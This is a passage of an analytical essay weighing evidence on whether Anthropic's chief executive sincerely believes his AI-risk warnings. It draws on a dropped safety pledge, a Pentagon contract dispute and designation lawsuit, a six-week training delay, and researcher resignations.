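If his account is accurate, this is good evidence of sincerity, because no customer or investor would have rewarded a company for holding back a product they had never heard of. But he called the decision "very commercially expensive", and nobody could have known at the time how expensive it would be, since ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. The decision therefore shows less determination than it would have if the company had known it was giving up something worth billions.

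Amodei's other example was that Anthropic's views on chip policy had made some of its suppliers "very angry". In 2025 he had clashed publicly with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reports that he called it an "outrageous lie" to say he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. Angering a company whose chips you need is risky. But the policy he supports, restricting sales of advanced chips to China, also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his stance is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the decision in 2022.

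### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic tried "not to make too many promises" and to keep the ones it made. In the week the episode came out, the company abandoned one of its central promises, which according to Landymore was not to train or release a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards.

This is the clearest evidence against Amodei by his own test. The pledge mattered because it could have forced Anthropic to stop when stopping was expensive. Without it, outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement when they have most reason to doubt it.

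A serious argument for dropping such a pledge is that if a careful company stops and careless ones carry on, the dangerous models arrive anyway, and the careful company has less influence over them. Anthropic argued along these lines in its June report *When A.I. Builds Itself*, saying that a slowdown would be good if it were possible but expressing concern about the "least cautious" developers. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. Either it hadn't thought the problem through, or the promise became harder to keep as the company grew. Amodei had come close to admitting this about a week before the episode, when he acknowledged to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (described in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

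### The Pentagon dispute

Landymore adds that Anthropic made the change while the Pentagon was threatening to end a $200 million contract unless the company relaxed its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. He doesn't show that the threat caused the change. The pledge limited what Anthropic would build, whereas the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of finished models.

Anthropic insisted on assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can discourage other military contractors from using Claude.

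Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

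The contract was worth only about 1.4% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's February rate, so the company could easily afford to lose it. A long fight with the American government was a much greater risk, and Anthropic could have avoided it by conceding. This makes the dispute the best evidence in Amodei's favour since the interview. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated claims about AI, gives him credit for it, writing in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that Amodei resisted while Altman signed a "weak, loophole-laden contract" with the Pentagon.

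Marcus also suggests that hype may have provoked the clash, because officials who keep hearing that AI will decide the course of history will want to control it. He mainly blames campaigners outside the companies, but Amodei had made similar claims. If Marcus is right, the warnings did Anthropic considerable commercial harm. That would support what Amodei told Kamath about his motives, but it would not show that issuing the warnings was wise.

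### The call to slow down

By September, Amodei was much more emphatic about slowing down than he had been with Kamath. In an interview the weekend he published an essay calling for a slowdown, he called the speed of AI's development a "warning sign" and said, "We need to slow down." The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him saying "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

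Eleven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

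Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only about 6% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and all of its competitors' work continue during the delay. If better methods have lately mattered more than large training runs, as Kaplan wrote that same week, postponing a large run slows progress less than it seems to.

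Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and by delaying six weeks it risked disappointing its new investors and losing customers to OpenAI or Google. A delay can hurt a company even if it barely affects the world. This one is therefore better evidence that Amodei means what he says than that one company can slow AI down, though six weeks is a modest sacrifice for someone who believes the technology could threaten humanity.

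### Whether a sincere company would stop

Newport thinks that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop immediately and try to make their competitors stop too, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. He considers both positions monstrous. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* is closer to the cynical view, arguing that Amodei is a chief executive like any other and wants to write his own rules.

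Newport too quickly dismisses a third possibility, which is Amodei's own position. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic's goal was to stay at the frontier while working on safety. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. Someone who fears a catastrophe would have good reason to keep the company going if its safety research and lobbying reduced that chance to 9%, but good reason to close it if the competition it adds raised the chance to 11%. Nobody can measure either effect, and Amodei has an enormous financial interest in believing that Anthropic lowers the risk.

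Newport replies that you don't have the right to do harm just because someone else might. He says that when the American biotechnology industry grew worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, it lobbied for limits rather than rushing to clone humans before China could. The example is helpful but imperfect, because cloning people offered companies little profit, whereas AI is already worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Anthropic.

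Some Anthropic researchers have left the company. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on AI safety, resigned about two weeks before Kamath released the interview. In a letter quoted by Fortune, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon left in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

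Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before they went on sale to the public, so he came closer than Amodei to what Kamath expected of a sincere critic of capitalism. Fortune (2026) admired this but found his account short on detail. Without specific decisions, outsiders can tell from his resignation how worried he was, but not whether Anthropic had done something its other employees would also condemn.

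The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in October 2026. Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic to lead alignment science, although he puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. If everyone like him took Bengio's advice, the companies would lose some of their most cautious people, but by staying they help build the systems they fear and make the companies look safer than they may be.

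Amodei's case for staying depends on AI advancing at much the same pace whether or not Anthropic takes part. His own story about 2022 makes that harder to accept, because he held Claude back for fear that a single release would start an arms race.
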